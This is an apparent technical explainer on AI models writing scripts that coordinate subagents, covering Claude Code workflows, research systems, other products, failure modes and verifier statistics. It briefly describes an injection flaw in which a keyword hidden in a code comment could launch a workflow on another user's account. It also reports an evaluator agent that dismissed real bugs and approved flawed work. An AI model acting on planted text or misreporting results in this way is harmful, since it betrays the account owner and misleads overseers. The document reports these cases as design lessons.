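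That drop is the most relevant finding for model-written programs, because a model that writes a whole script in advance also plans before it has seen any results. But the drop probably overstates the problem. Wang, Xu and colleagues had trained their designer to plan in stages, so planning everything at once was unfamiliar to it. A script can also include branches that respond to results, if the model thinks of them beforehand.

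### Free-form programs written for one task

When the model writes ordinary code, it is no longer limited to a list of operators. Claude Code's dynamic workflows take this approach, and so does an experimental feature of Pydantic AI, a Python toolkit for building agents. In the Pydantic AI feature, which Sanchez describes in *When agents build agents*, a developer defines a roster of specialist agents, such as a reviewer that looks for one class of bug and a fixer that makes the smallest possible repair. The main agent then writes a Python program that calls these specialists as functions. The program might start ten reviews at once, take a vote on the findings and retry the reviews that failed. As in Claude Code, only the final value returns to the main agent's context.

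The model therefore decides how the specialists work together, while the developer chooses the specialists and their tools. In Pydantic AI, an agent can also write new capabilities for itself, but these take effect only in the next run. One reason is that model providers charge less for text they have recently processed, and changing the tools, which come at the start of the prompt, would mean paying full price for the whole history again.

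### Programs inside a fixed outer loop

A model can also write its program a piece at a time. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) presents such a system for inputs too long for a context window. The harness stores the user's input as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only the input's length, its opening and instructions for reading parts of it. The model then writes code that can search the text, split it into pieces and call a model on each piece in a loop. The harness runs the code, keeps the variables, shows the model only a short extract of what the code prints, and prompts it for the next piece of code. The process ends when the code sets a variable called "Final".

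This arrangement lets the model change its approach after seeing early results, which it can't do when it writes a script only once. If it finds a shared login component in the seventh route file, it can write different code for the remaining 43. The harness still controls the handover from one turn to the next, and the model can't change it.

The table shows scores for GPT-5. "No sub-calls" means the code could handle the text but not call a model. At depth 1, the code could call an ordinary model (the smaller GPT-5-mini), and at depths 2 and 3, the models it called could write programs of their own.

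| Task | GPT-5 alone | No sub-calls | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code project | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Research across 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Labelling and counting every entry (OOLONG) | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Comparing all pairs of entries (OOLONG-Pairs) | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |

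On the first two tasks, most of the gain came from keeping the text out of the context window. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, did about as well on them (64.0 and 94.0) when it had the text in a file. Calling a model from inside the code mattered when the answer depended on nearly every entry or pair of entries, and OpenCode scored only 4.8 on the task involving pairs. Nesting the calls more deeply clearly helped only on that task, which has just 20 questions. For an audit of 50 routes, a loop that calls a model on each file is probably enough, and there is little reason to let those calls start programs of their own.

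### When the model's output is the orchestrator

*Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) describes a harness without a fixed loop. The harness runs whatever program the model writes, and the next turn happens only if that program calls the model again. The program also composes the prompt for that call.

O'Connor gives an exact meaning to the idea that a harness limits a model's control. An agent is a machine with three parts, (S, p, h):

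- S is the set of states. A state is everything the software holds when it is about to call the model, such as the conversation and the values of variables.
- p is the prompt function. It turns a state into the prompt that the model receives, so p: S → P, where P is the set of possible prompts.
- h is the harness function. It takes a state and the model's output and gives the next state, so h: S × C → S ∪ {1, ↑}, where C is the set of possible outputs. The symbol 1 means that the machine has stopped, and ↑ means that the computation runs forever without reaching another model call.

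The orchestration policy at a state x is the function c ↦ h(x, c), which gives the next state for every output c the model might write. Roughly, the policy is fixed if there are states that no output can produce. In an ordinary agent, the next state is always the old conversation plus the new output and its result. Even if the model identifies an early search as useless, no output it writes can remove that search from the next state.

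In a self-programmed state, the model can bring about any state of the machine by choosing its output. More exactly, it can reach an equivalent copy of any state, one that gives the model the same prompts and responds to its outputs in the same way. O'Connor proves that a very short program creates such a state:

let c = lm q in eval c

This means "call the model with prompt q, name its output c, and run c as a program". The model could then set up any agent loop that a computer can run, including the ordinary one. A developer could write any of these loops too, but here the model chooses which one to use.

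This required a new programming language, SPELL, because the model's output is both the program and the text it reads on the next turn. If the second program contained the first and ran from the top, it would repeat every tool call the first had made. SPELL therefore lets only the last expression in a program call tools or models, and treats earlier expressions as plain text.

O'Connor tested whether GPT-5.4 could write programs that coordinate several model calls, using three small games. GPT-5.4 succeeded in all 8 trials of an auction, where the program asks three model calls for sealed bids and picks the highest. It succeeded in 4 of 8 trials of telephone, where each call rephrases a sentence and passes it to the next, and in 7 of 8 trials of twenty questions, where other calls guess a secret by asking yes-or-no questions. In a harder version, the calls had to run in the background while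 the main program continued. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 9 of 24 trials of this version, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 22 of 24.

On ordinary tasks, the models made little use of this freedom. They mostly recreated the usual loop, grouped their tool calls and removed old results from their context. O'Connor found only two attempts to delegate work to other agents, both probably harmful. With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 fixed 171 of 300 software bugs in SPELL and 172 in Codex, and SPELL cost less. On a benchmark of everyday app use, it completed 42.1% of tasks in SPELL and 63.2% in Codex. No model has been trained to use SPELL, whereas OpenAI probably trained GPT-5.4 with a harness like Codex in mind, so the comparison is better evidence about today's models than about the limits of the design.

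### What code can guarantee

There are two main reasons to let the model write more of the control flow. It can tailor the program to the task, using what it has just found in the project. It could also save developers work. They now spend much of their effort on rules for context, delegation and retries, and O'Connor thinks that models could learn to choose among these themselves. The evidence that developers' work can be automated is fairly good, because automatic searches have matched or beaten hand-built harnesses on several benchmarks. The evidence that tailoring the program helps is weaker. DyFlow showed an advantage but used a specially trained planner, and models without such training mostly didn't use the extra freedom O'Connor gave them.

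Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that code should control the order of the work and call the model only where a step needs judgement. In their example, an agent fetches eight web pages, summarises each and writes a report. If the model runs the loop, it may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early, because it samples each output, including its decisions about what to do next, from a range of likely ones. A rule in the prompt makes the right decision more likely but can't guarantee it, whereas the programming language ensures that a loop in code runs eight times.

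They add that small risks build up over a long task. If a model makes each decision correctly with probability q, and the decisions are independent, it makes n correct decisions in a row with probability qⁿ. For 50 decisions, this is about 61% when q is 0.99 and about 95% when q is 0.999. The real risk may be lower, because an agent that skips a file can notice and go back. A strong enough model may also fail so rarely that the risk is acceptable. But neither point guarantees that the model will never fail, which matters for a rule such as "never write to the live database".

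Qi and colleagues also report that their agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 86.8% of tasks on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld within 15 steps. The public leaderboard lists 72.1% for the same model with up to 100 steps. This is encouraging, but the two systems may differ in more than what controls the loop, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the difference in control. Qi and colleagues accept that open-ended research with no known structure may suit an agent that directs itself.

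Their argument requires code to be in control, but a person doesn't have to have written it. They even allow a model to propose new functions, which become part of the program once they pass tests. A model-written workflow therefore meets half of their demand. Once the runtime has the script, its loop over the route files is as dependable as a developer's, and a check that the script places before every write will run each time.

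But the model wrote the script by the same kind of sampling, so errors can now come from how it writes the rules instead of how it follows them. The script may work from an incomplete list, or it may check that a route file mentions a login when it should check that the route requires one. GPT-5.4 scored 4 out of 8 in the telephone game, which shows that models can get even a simple loop wrong, at least in an unfamiliar language.

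An agent that makes a bad decision about one file may still handle the next one correctly, whereas a wrong condition in a script affects all 50 files in the same way. But a person can read and test the script before the real run, which is impossible with decisions that a model has not made yet. HarnessX and the grown harnesses of Li and colleagues both rely on this kind of testing, with a fixed program that decides whether to keep a model's edit. This is possible because they have many scored tasks, while a one-off job has few or none. If the model also writes the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both the script and its tests.

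A rule that must hold for every possible script therefore belongs in code that the model doesn't write. Even SPELL, the freest design, lets the user decide whether programs can write files. In the route audit, the owner could fix two rules and leave the rest to the model: subagents may read files but not change them, and the number of results must match the number of routes that the web application lists when it starts.

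## Running a workflow the model has written

After the model writes its script, ordinary software runs it. Claude Code is the best documented case. The audit of 50 web routes for missing login checks shows the steps between the request and the answer.

### From the request to the answer

The owner of the web application can ask for a workflow in ordinary words, include the keyword `ultracode` in the request, or switch on a setting of the same name that lets the main agent decide when a task warrants a workflow. The keyword now works only when a person types it. Before version 2.1.210 of Claude Code, it also worked in text that other software passed into the session, such as a comment on a proposed code change, so whoever wrote the comment could start a workflow on someone else's account.

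The main agent writes the script, and Claude Code saves a copy that the owner can read, edit or compare with an earlier one. Depending on the settings, the owner may have to approve the launch. The runtime then executes the script in the background, so the owner can keep using the session. A progress view shows each subagent's prompt, recent tool calls and token use. From there the owner can pause the run, or stop or restart a single subagent.

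When the script finishes, the main agent receives only its return value and reports to the owner. If the script leaves a problem out of that value, the main agent normally cannot know about it.

### What the script contains

The sample audit script in Anthropic's manual comes down to three statements, shown here with shorter prompts:

```javascript
const found = await agent('List the route files.', { schema: fileList })
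const audits = await pipeline(found.files, file => agent(`Audit ${file}.`))
return audits.filter(Boolean)
```

The function `agent()` starts one subagent with the prompt in quotation marks. The word `await` makes the script wait for the subagent's answer, which the script stores in the variable `found`.

A subagent normally answers in prose, which a loop can't use reliably, so the `schema` option sets the form of the answer. Here, the answer must be an object with a `files` field that lists file names. Claude Code checks the answer against the schema, and the call fails if the subagent gives no valid answer in five attempts. The schema controls only the form, so a list with only 47 of the 50 files still passes.

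The second statement does the fan-out by calling `pipeline()`, which takes the list and starts a subagent for each file, with the file's name in the prompt. `pipeline()` can also take several stages, such as an audit followed by a check of that audit, and each file then moves through them independently of the others.

A related function, `parallel()`, starts a set of tasks and waits until all of them have finished. If one route's audit takes 15 minutes, all 50 verifiers have to wait for it with `parallel()`, but only that route's verifier waits with `pipeline()`. According to *Claude Code dynamic workflows*, a set of notes from June 2026, the model's instructions for these functions steer it towards `pipeline()` and treat waiting for all tasks as an exception that needs a reason. Removing duplicates from the findings would be such a reason, because that step needs all the findings at once.

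The script can also choose a model for each subagent and, as Anthropic points out, decide whether a subagent works in its own copy of the project. Separate copies keep two subagents from overwriting each other's edits. The audit doesn't need them because its subagents only read.

The results are in ordinary variables, so the script can count, sort or merge them without calling a model. The third statement, for example, removes empty results, which can cause the audit to lose routes.

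### Why the script cannot open a file

The script can't read or write files, run commands or load code libraries, because Anthropic wants subagents to do the work and the script to coordinate them. Every action on the project is therefore a subagent's tool call, which goes through the harness's usual permission checks. A faulty script can't delete a file directly, but it can send a subagent to the wrong one.

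This protection can make the list of route files less reliable. A single command could list them exactly, but the script has to start a subagent to run that command and copy the list into its answer, and a model can leave something out. The manual's full prompt also asks only for files whose names end in `.ts`, so the audit would miss a route in an older `.js` file.

The June notes describe a workaround. The main agent can draw up the list before the run and pass it to the script in a variable called `args`. The owner can use the same variable to supply the list of routes that the application prints when it starts.

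### Resuming a run

A long run may stop partway because the owner pauses it or something fails. The runtime saves each subagent's result so that a later launch doesn't have to repeat everything. To resume, the runtime runs the script again from the top. When the script reaches a call that matches one from the earlier run, the runtime can return the saved result without starting a subagent.

This works only if the script makes the same calls each time, so the runtime blocks the clock and random numbers. A prompt containing the current time would change on the second launch and no longer match the saved result, and a script that picked ten routes at random would pick a different ten. A script that needs today's date can receive it through `args`. A subagent that runs again may still answer the same prompt differently.

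On a relaunch, the runtime goes through the subagents in the order they started and reruns everything from the first one that failed or no longer matches the earlier run. Suppose a script started subagents A, B, C and D, and B failed. On the next launch, the runtime returns A's saved result but runs B, C and D again, even if C and D had finished. If the owner edits the script so that it starts A, C, B and D, the second subagent no longer matches, so C, B and D run again although their prompts haven't changed.

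The rule is stricter than the audit needs, since no route's audit depends on another's. It makes more sense when subagents edit files, because C may have read a file that B changed.

In the audit, if the subagent for the tenth route fails and the owner relaunches the script, the rule means that the runtime reuses the file list and the first nine audits but repeats the other 41. The script can avoid this by collecting the failed routes after the first pass and starting new subagents for those alone. It has to include this step from the beginning, because adding it later requires a relaunch, which triggers the 41 repeats. The owner can also start a separate run for the missing route.

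Stopping the whole run is less disruptive than a failure. Subagents that were still working start over, but Claude Code doesn't count them as failed. Stopping only one subagent does count as a failure.

Repeated work can cause trouble when subagents make changes. If a subagent produces no output for too long, Claude Code restarts it up to five times. Each new attempt gets the original prompt but no record of the previous attempt, whose file changes remain. An auditor can read its file again, but a subagent that converts files to another language may find a file half converted. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the manual for a related feature, advises developers to make tool calls idempotent where possible, so that repeating a call has no further effect.

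According to the June notes, Claude Code originally discarded saved results when the user exited. It now keeps them with the session, according to the current manual, so a user who reopens that session can relaunch the run. A new session starts from the beginning. If Claude Code can't find the results of an earlier run, the relaunch fails with an error, which prevents the user from paying for the whole job twice without noticing.

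### What the limits allow

The runtime sets three limits on the size of a run:

| What it limits | Value |
|---|---|
| Subagents working at the same time | 16 by default, adjustable from 1 to 256 |
| Subagents in one run | 1,000 |
| Items in one call of `pipeline()` or `parallel()` | 4,096 |

If one subagent lists the files and each route then needs k subagents, an audit of n routes uses 1 + k × n subagents. For 50 routes with one auditor and one verifier each, this is 1 + 2 × 50 = 101. The limit of 1,000 subagents per run leaves 999 for the routes, so one run can audit at most 999 ÷ k routes, rounded down.

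| Subagents for each route | Total for 50 routes | Longest list in one run |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 51 | 999 |
| One auditor and one verifier | 101 | 499 |
| One auditor and three verifiers | 201 | 249 |

An audit that uses one subagent per item reaches the limit of 1,000 subagents before the limit of 4,096 items. The runtime rejects a list of more than 4,096 items with an error. Truncating the list instead would silently drop part of the work.

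A project with 1,000 routes and three verifiers for each audit is too big for one run, but it fits if the script gives each auditor five routes. The 200 audits then need 1 + 4 × 200 = 801 subagents. The owner can also divide the job into several runs. Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, the JavaScript toolkit, used a different workflow for each stage. As Anthropic describes it, one workflow worked out how long the new program could safely refer to each piece of data, and another translated the files. A repair loop then ran until the build and tests succeeded, and a later workflow looked for unnecessary copying of data.

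The limit on simultaneous subagents affects only how long the run takes. Suppose each of the 100 auditors and verifiers needs three minutes. With 16 working at once, they finish in seven rounds, or 21 minutes. Running one after another, they would take five hours. If the script waits for every audit to finish before it starts any verifier, the run takes eight rounds, or 24 minutes.

Smaller computers run fewer subagents at once. In June, the default limit was two fewer than the number of processor cores, up to 16, so a laptop with eight cores would run six at once and take 51 minutes to finish the same audit. Raising the limit shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of tokens.

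### What a run costs

Claude Code shows a "Large workflow" warning when a script schedules more than 25 subagents or is projected to use more than 1.5 million tokens. The audit with 101 subagents is far over the first threshold. It also passes the second if the average subagent uses more than about 14,850 tokens, which is likely, since a route file alone has about 4,000. The warning doesn't pause the run, and users who turn on the `ultracode` setting don't see it.

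Starting the subagents can account for much of the token use, because each one receives its own instructions and tool descriptions. If these take up 10,000 tokens, the 101 subagents take in about a million tokens before opening any files, five times the 200,000 tokens in the route files.

When a script starts many similar subagents, Claude Code starts one first and holds back the others for up to five seconds, until the first begins to answer. The others can then reuse the shared opening of the prompt at the discounted price for recently processed text. Subagents can share an opening only if they have the same model, effort level, type, tools, output schema and working directory. Auditors therefore can't share one with verifiers that have a different schema, and subagents that each work in a separate copy of the project can't share one at all.

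The model partly decides how many subagents to use. By default, Claude Code advises it to aim for fewer than ten, or fewer than five on the cheapest paid plan, unless the request calls for more. With nine subagents, one could list the files and eight could audit six or seven routes each. The instructions and tool descriptions would then take up only 90,000 tokens. But an auditor with seven files may stop after five, which is a smaller version of the problem the workflow was meant to solve. If an auditor failed, the audit would also miss six or seven routes instead of one. An owner who wants a subagent for every route can ask for that in the request.

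According to the June notes, the main conversation and its workflows share any token budget the user sets, and `agent()` raises an error once the budget runs out.

The owner can run a small trial before the audit to measure how many tokens each subagent uses on average, then put that figure into the formula. If a trial on five routes uses 11 subagents and 220,000 tokens, the average is 20,000, and the full audit will need about two million tokens.

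### How a route can vanish from the report

When a route's subagent fails, the sample script silently drops that route. `pipeline()` records the failure as `null`, JavaScript's marker for an absent value, and `audits.filter(Boolean)` removes it. Only a failure of the subagent that lists the files stops the run with an error. In a security audit, a reader may assume that a missing route is safe because no problem was reported for it.

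A `null` appears when the user stops a subagent, when the connection to the model fails permanently, or when all six attempts stall. In a fan-out, a `null` probably also appears when a subagent can't produce an answer in the required form or when the token budget runs out.

A run can lose many routes at once if the owner's subscription reaches its usage limit. In an interactive session, Claude Code usually pauses the run until the limit resets. In an unattended run, such as a scheduled nightly audit, the affected subagents fail. If the limit takes effect after 30 routes, the script could return only those 30 results and finish without reporting an error.

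The statement that removes `null` also removes empty text. If a subagent with no schema finds no problem and returns an empty answer, its route disappears just like a route that no subagent checked. A schema that requires a verdict for every route prevents this.

Comparing the number of files with the number of results would show that routes are missing, but not which ones. Two lines in place of the sample's last statement identify them:

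```javascript
const missing = found.files.filter((file, i) => !audits[i])
return { listed: found.files.length, missing, results: audits.filter(Boolean) }
```

This works because `pipeline()` keeps the results in the order of the list, so the tenth result belongs to the tenth file. The first line collects every file that has no result. The second returns the length of the list, the missing files and the results. If two subagents fail on a list of 50 files, the main agent receives the total and a list of the two files that have no audit. The script can also retry the missing files once before it returns.

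This check can't find a file that the first subagent left off its list, so the owner still needs to compare that list with the application's own. Neither check catches a wrong verdict.

Verifiers can cause a similar loss. If a script keeps only confirmed findings, it can drop a real one, such as a missing login check, because the verifier failed. Claude Code's built-in research workflow avoids this by listing a claim as unverified in its report when its verifiers can't check it. A route audit could do the same with its findings.

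Codex has a built-in function for spreadsheet files that starts one subagent per row. OpenAI's *Subagents* explains that if a subagent ends without reporting a result, Codex keeps its row in the output and marks it with an error. The user can then see which results are missing without writing a check.

### Equivalents in other products

The closest equivalent is in GitHub Copilot. GitHub's *Dynamic workflows in Copilot CLI and the Copilot app* (2026) announced a public preview on 1 October. The user or Copilot writes a program that controls when agents are involved and how their results are used. Unlike a Claude Code script, the program can run commands and call other services itself. It can also prompt the user for input or pause at a checkpoint.

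In the route audit, a Copilot program could therefore list the files with an ordinary command and let the owner inspect the list before any audit begins. Claude Code would need a subagent to list the files, and separate workflows for the steps before and after the inspection. But a mistake in a Copilot program can affect the project directly, because the program doesn't have to go through a subagent.

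GitHub recommends the feature for processes that a team will repeat, as well as for single tasks that need clear stages, checks or limits. Sizikov (2026), writing as a Copilot user in *Dynamic Workflows*, also stresses repetition. Copilot's agents could already use fixed scripts as tools, but a model still coordinated the agents, and users had no good way to share that coordination. A program lets users save the coordination and share it.

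OpenAI offers the two halves of the idea as separate features. With Programmatic Tool Calling, a model writes JavaScript that calls tools in loops or in parallel. Much like a Claude Code script, the program has no direct access to files, the network or a command line, but it coordinates tools rather than subagents. OpenAI recommends it for predictable steps whose results code can filter or combine, and advises against it when the model has to judge each result before choosing the next step. OpenAI also advises having the program return a clear failure when a required result is missing, which the sample audit script doesn't do.

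OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes a beta feature in which a root model starts subagents, sends them messages and waits for their answers. By default, three subagents work at once. OpenAI sets no fixed limit on how many subagents a run can create or how many levels deep they can go. The model decides what happens next, and OpenAI recommends using one agent when a job needs "a fixed, deterministic execution graph", meaning steps in a set order. Claude Code's scripts are meant to provide a set order for jobs with many agents.

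An example in OpenAI's *Agents API* uses both features in a single session, but it still tells the model to delegate when useful. A developer could connect the two features by writing a tool that starts an agent and letting programs call that tool. In Codex, too, the model usually coordinates the subagents itself. On the highest setting, Ultra, the model can delegate suitable work without a request from the user.

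There is less evidence for Google. *One prompt, four (sub)agents, and ninety seconds to get a working app* (2026) demonstrates Antigravity, Google's tool for building software with agents. The root agent starts subagents with separate contexts and shuts them down at the end, which is closer to OpenAI's Multi-agent than to a script. The demonstration is from June, so Google may have added more since.

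Several open-source projects let a model write the coordinating code. In LangChain's Deep Agents, a toolkit for building agents, the model writes JavaScript that divides work among subagents. LangChain's *Use interpreters to dispatch and orchestrate Deep Agents subagents from code* explains that this code can use loops, branches and parallel batches, and notes that the interpreter is in beta. LangChain says Claude Code's workflows and recursive language models use the same idea. In dcode, LangChain's coding agent, users start this process by asking for a "workflow", as they do in Claude Code.

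Sébastien's *Codex Dynamic Workflows* describes a prototype extension for Pi, a small open-source harness, that copies Claude Code's design more closely. It has the same `agent()`, `parallel()` and `pipeline()` functions. It also blocks access to the clock and random numbers, a restriction that is most useful for resuming runs, which the prototype can't do yet.

NVIDIA's framework NOOA gives the model's code much more freedom. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents Native Python Object-Oriented Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model writes Python one piece at a time and sees each piece's output before writing the next. The model can define a function by giving only a description and a return type. When the program calls that function, a model does the work, and the harness checks that the result has the right type. The program can call the function on a batch of items at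 once, which is a fan-out in ordinary Python.

In NOOA, as in Claude Code, large data can stay in variables. For a list of 100 numbers, for example, the model's prompt shows only the list's length and its first five and last five numbers, while the model's code can use all of them. But NOOA's code can also import libraries and query databases directly. Like a recursive language model, the model in NOOA can change its approach after seeing early results.

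## Dividing the work and checking the results

A script that starts 50 subagents needs a plan for what each one does and what happens to its answer. Anthropic names six patterns that Claude might use in its scripts, alone or in combination. Three are mainly for dividing the work, and the others are mainly for judging it.

### Patterns that divide the work

*Classify and act* suits a mixed set of items, such as a support queue. One subagent reads an item and returns a category, and the script uses its rule for that category to choose the next step. Anthropic also suggests using the pattern to choose a model. A classifier can check how large a part of the project is before the script sends a question about it to Sonnet or to the more expensive Opus. If the classifier mislabels a security report as "billing", the report gets an answer about billing even when every later step works correctly,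 because no later step checks the category. An "unsure" category that sends items to a person catches some of these errors, but not those where the classifier is confident in the wrong category.

*Fan out and synthesise* suits a job with many separate items. After a fan-out like the one in the route audit, one more subagent merges the results. The script holds the list of items and the results, and waits for all the results before the merge. If the merging subagent turns 50 reports into one page, it may leave out the only report of a rare fault, and nobody reading the page could tell. The script still has the reports, so it can number the findings, require the merging subagent to return the numbers it used, and print the unused findings below the summary. Splitting the work can also leave a subagent without information it needs, such as the answer options of a multiple-choice question.

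*Loop until done* suits tasks where the amount of work is unknown, such as clearing every error from a log. The script starts new subagents in rounds until a stopping rule is met, such as a round finding nothing new. It must store the rule, all findings so far and a maximum number of rounds. Without that maximum, the loop may never end, because subagents can reword an old finding so that the script counts it as new, or make two fixes that undo each other. The rule can also end the loop too soon. Suppose one fault remains and each round has a one-in-three chance of finding it. A single round then misses it 67% of the time, and three in a row miss it 30% of the time. A round may also come back empty because its subagents failed, so the script should count only rounds that finished.

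### Patterns that judge the work

In *adversarial verification*, a separate subagent tries to refute each result, using a rubric (a list of criteria). The script holds the rubric, pairs each result with its verdict, and needs a rule for verdicts that never arrive. Anthropic recommends one verifier for each project rule that an agent keeps breaking. A verifier can miss errors that the rubric doesn't cover. If the rubric only requires a route file to mention a login check, a file that imports the check but never calls it will pass. The prompt's wording can also steer a verifier toward the answer the main agent expects.

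*Generate and filter* suits tasks that have no existing list to work through, such as coming up with names, designs or explanations for a bug. Subagents produce many candidates, and the script collects them all, removes duplicates and keeps those that do best against a rubric. If the generating subagents can also see the rubric, a poor one harms both the candidates and the selection. An engineer at Anthropic gave the same design criteria to an agent that built web pages and an agent that graded them. The phrase "museum quality" in the criteria pushed the designs toward one particular look. Scores generally rose from version to version, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one.

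A *tournament* helps when comparing two attempts is easier than scoring one. Several subagents try the same task in different ways, a judge compares their attempts in pairs, and the script keeps track of the bracket. Anthropic also recommends tournaments for sorting long lists, such as support tickets by severity. Finding the most severe of 1,000 tickets takes 999 comparisons, just within the limit of 1,000 subagents per run. Sorting all 1,000 takes at least about 8,500, which is a good reason to sort them into rough groups first, as Anthropic also suggests.

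The judge is often noisy. If it picks the better of two attempts 80% of the time, the best of 16 attempts wins all four knockout rounds only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Taking the majority of three judgements for each pair raises this to 64%, provided the judge's errors are random. Repetition doesn't remove a consistent preference for longer answers. A preference for whichever answer comes first is easier to deal with, because the script can show each pair in both orders.

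### Failures in earlier multi-agent systems

Researchers were cataloguing such failures before widely used products let models write their own workflows. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven multi-agent frameworks. Experts read 150 records of runs and sorted the failures into 14 types. They agreed closely (κ = 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A model labelled the full dataset of more than 1,600 records.

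System design problems, such as an agent not knowing when to stop, made up 44.2% of the failures. Misalignment between agents, such as one withholding information another needs, made up 32.3%, and poor checking of results made up 23.5%. Verifiers often checked only surface features, such as whether a program compiled. When the researchers added a check against the task's overall goal to one system, its success rate rose by 15.6%. The percentages are out of date because the models came from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, but the types of failure have held up better.

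*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found two of the three groups of failures again in case studies of agents that estimate probabilities. In one case, the agents criticised one another until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, later stages of a pipeline produced a confident probability without checking that the earlier evidence had any substance. A third case, in which the agents drifted to a middle value, didn't fit any single type well. A few case studies can confirm that these failures still happen, but they can't show how often.

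Other follow-up work is narrower in scope. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies failures that occur when agents deliberate over several rounds. Much of that doesn't apply to a typical model-written workflow, because its subagents report to a script instead of exchanging messages with one another. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) uses a map of which agent communicates with which to help diagnose failures, and a workflow's script already contains that map.

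Answers in the wrong format are a more ordinary kind of failure, but they matter a lot to scripts. *MASLab* (2025) examined a system called AgentVerse running on a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct. Format errors caused 53% of its failures on a set of exam questions and 57% on a set of mathematics problems. *MASLab* chose this case because it was an outlier, and current models probably do much better, but it shows why Claude Code checks answers against a schema before the script uses them.

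### What a verifier gains and loses

Suppose that 10 of a project's 500 files contain a fault. A finder runs one subagent per file, catches 80% of the faulty files and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. A verifier then reads each report, keeps 90% of the true ones and rejects 80% of the false ones. Precision is the share of reports that are true, and recall is the share of the 10 faulty files that the reports include.

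| | True reports | False reports | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finder alone | 8 | 24.5 | 25% | 80% |
| Finder and verifier | 7.2 | 4.9 | 60% | 72% |

The finder's precision is low mainly because clean files are so common: 5% of 490 is three times as many as 80% of 10. The verifier improves this by a fixed factor. If it keeps a share t of the true reports and lets through a share f of the false ones, then

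true ÷ false after checking = (t ÷ f) × (true ÷ false before checking)

Here t ÷ f is 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5, so the check raises the ratio of true to false reports from about 1:3 to about 3:2. The verifier reads only the reports, so it adds only about 33 subagents to the original 500.

But checking can't recover the two faulty files that the finder missed, and it wrongly rejects some that the finder caught. In a security audit, where a missed fault may do far more harm than a false alarm, the script should move rejected reports to a second list instead of deleting them.

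### When finder and verifier make the same mistakes

The calculation assumes that the verifier's mistakes are independent of the finder's, but often they aren't. If both subagents miss a shared component that checks the login for a whole folder of routes, both will report those routes as unprotected.

Suppose that a share s of the false reports comes from mistakes that the verifier shares, and that it passes all of those. It still rejects 80% of the others, so the share of false reports it lets through is

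f = s + 0.2 × (1 − s)

The last column of the table adds a second verifier on the same model and keeps only the reports that both confirm.

| Share of false reports from shared mistakes (s) | False reports left by one verifier | Precision, one verifier | Precision, two verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.9 | 60% | 87% |
| 25% | 9.8 | 42% | 49% |
| 50% | 14.7 | 33% | 34% |
| 100% | 24.5 | 23% | 21% |

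Recall is 72% with one verifier and 65% with two, whatever the value of s. When half of the false reports come from shared mistakes, adding a second verifier therefore removes true findings and adds almost no precision. When all of the false reports come from shared mistakes, even one verifier is worse than none.

Models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On a separate leaderboard of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

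Using a verifier from another company helps only modestly. Other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2.2 percentage points more often than two from different companies on the first leaderboard, and 6.6 points more often on the second. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the grading model marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same error. The 60% figure can't be used as s in the table, because a verifier judges one specific report rather than choosing among four options. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. But the result still undermines the assumption that s is zero.

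Self-preference is a different problem, in which a model judge favours its own answers. It can extend to answers from other models in the judge's family. It is hard to measure because the favoured answer may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that models that do well on a task are generally accurate judges of it, so a strong model's preference for its own answers may be partly justified.

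Newer studies try to separate the two explanations, with mixed results. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measured how much more a judge favoured a related model than human raters did, then subtracted the same difference for six unrelated judges. Some of the excess remained for most pairs of judge and model. In *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly more lenient toward their own families, but not enough to change the ranking of the models. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no effect in three families, where the differences were under 0.04 standard deviations. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) treats family preference as an error that a panel of judges from several families can estimate and correct without a reference score for every answer.

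Self-preference therefore looks real but often small, and shared mistakes are probably the larger problem for factual checks. Giving the verifier its own context, as Anthropic advises, hides the finder's reasoning from it but doesn't give it any knowledge that the finder lacked.

A separate context doesn't guarantee a strict check either. In early runs of the Anthropic engineer's harness for building whole applications, the evaluator found real bugs, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. The engineer had to read the evaluator's logs and rewrite its prompt several times before it graded reasonably. Even then, it missed bugs in deeply nested features. With Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluator was worth its cost only on work that the generator couldn't yet do reliably alone. A verifier running on the same model may well be less reliable on that work too.

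A check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement avoids much of this. For example, sending a request to each route without logging in shows which ones allow access.

### The rewrite of Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is a first-hand account of a rewrite that combined reviewing subagents with checks by ordinary software. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language in which programmers themselves write most of the code that frees memory. Errors in that code caused many of Bun's crashes and leaks, and Rust's compiler rejects many such errors. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 in about 50 workflows over 11 days.

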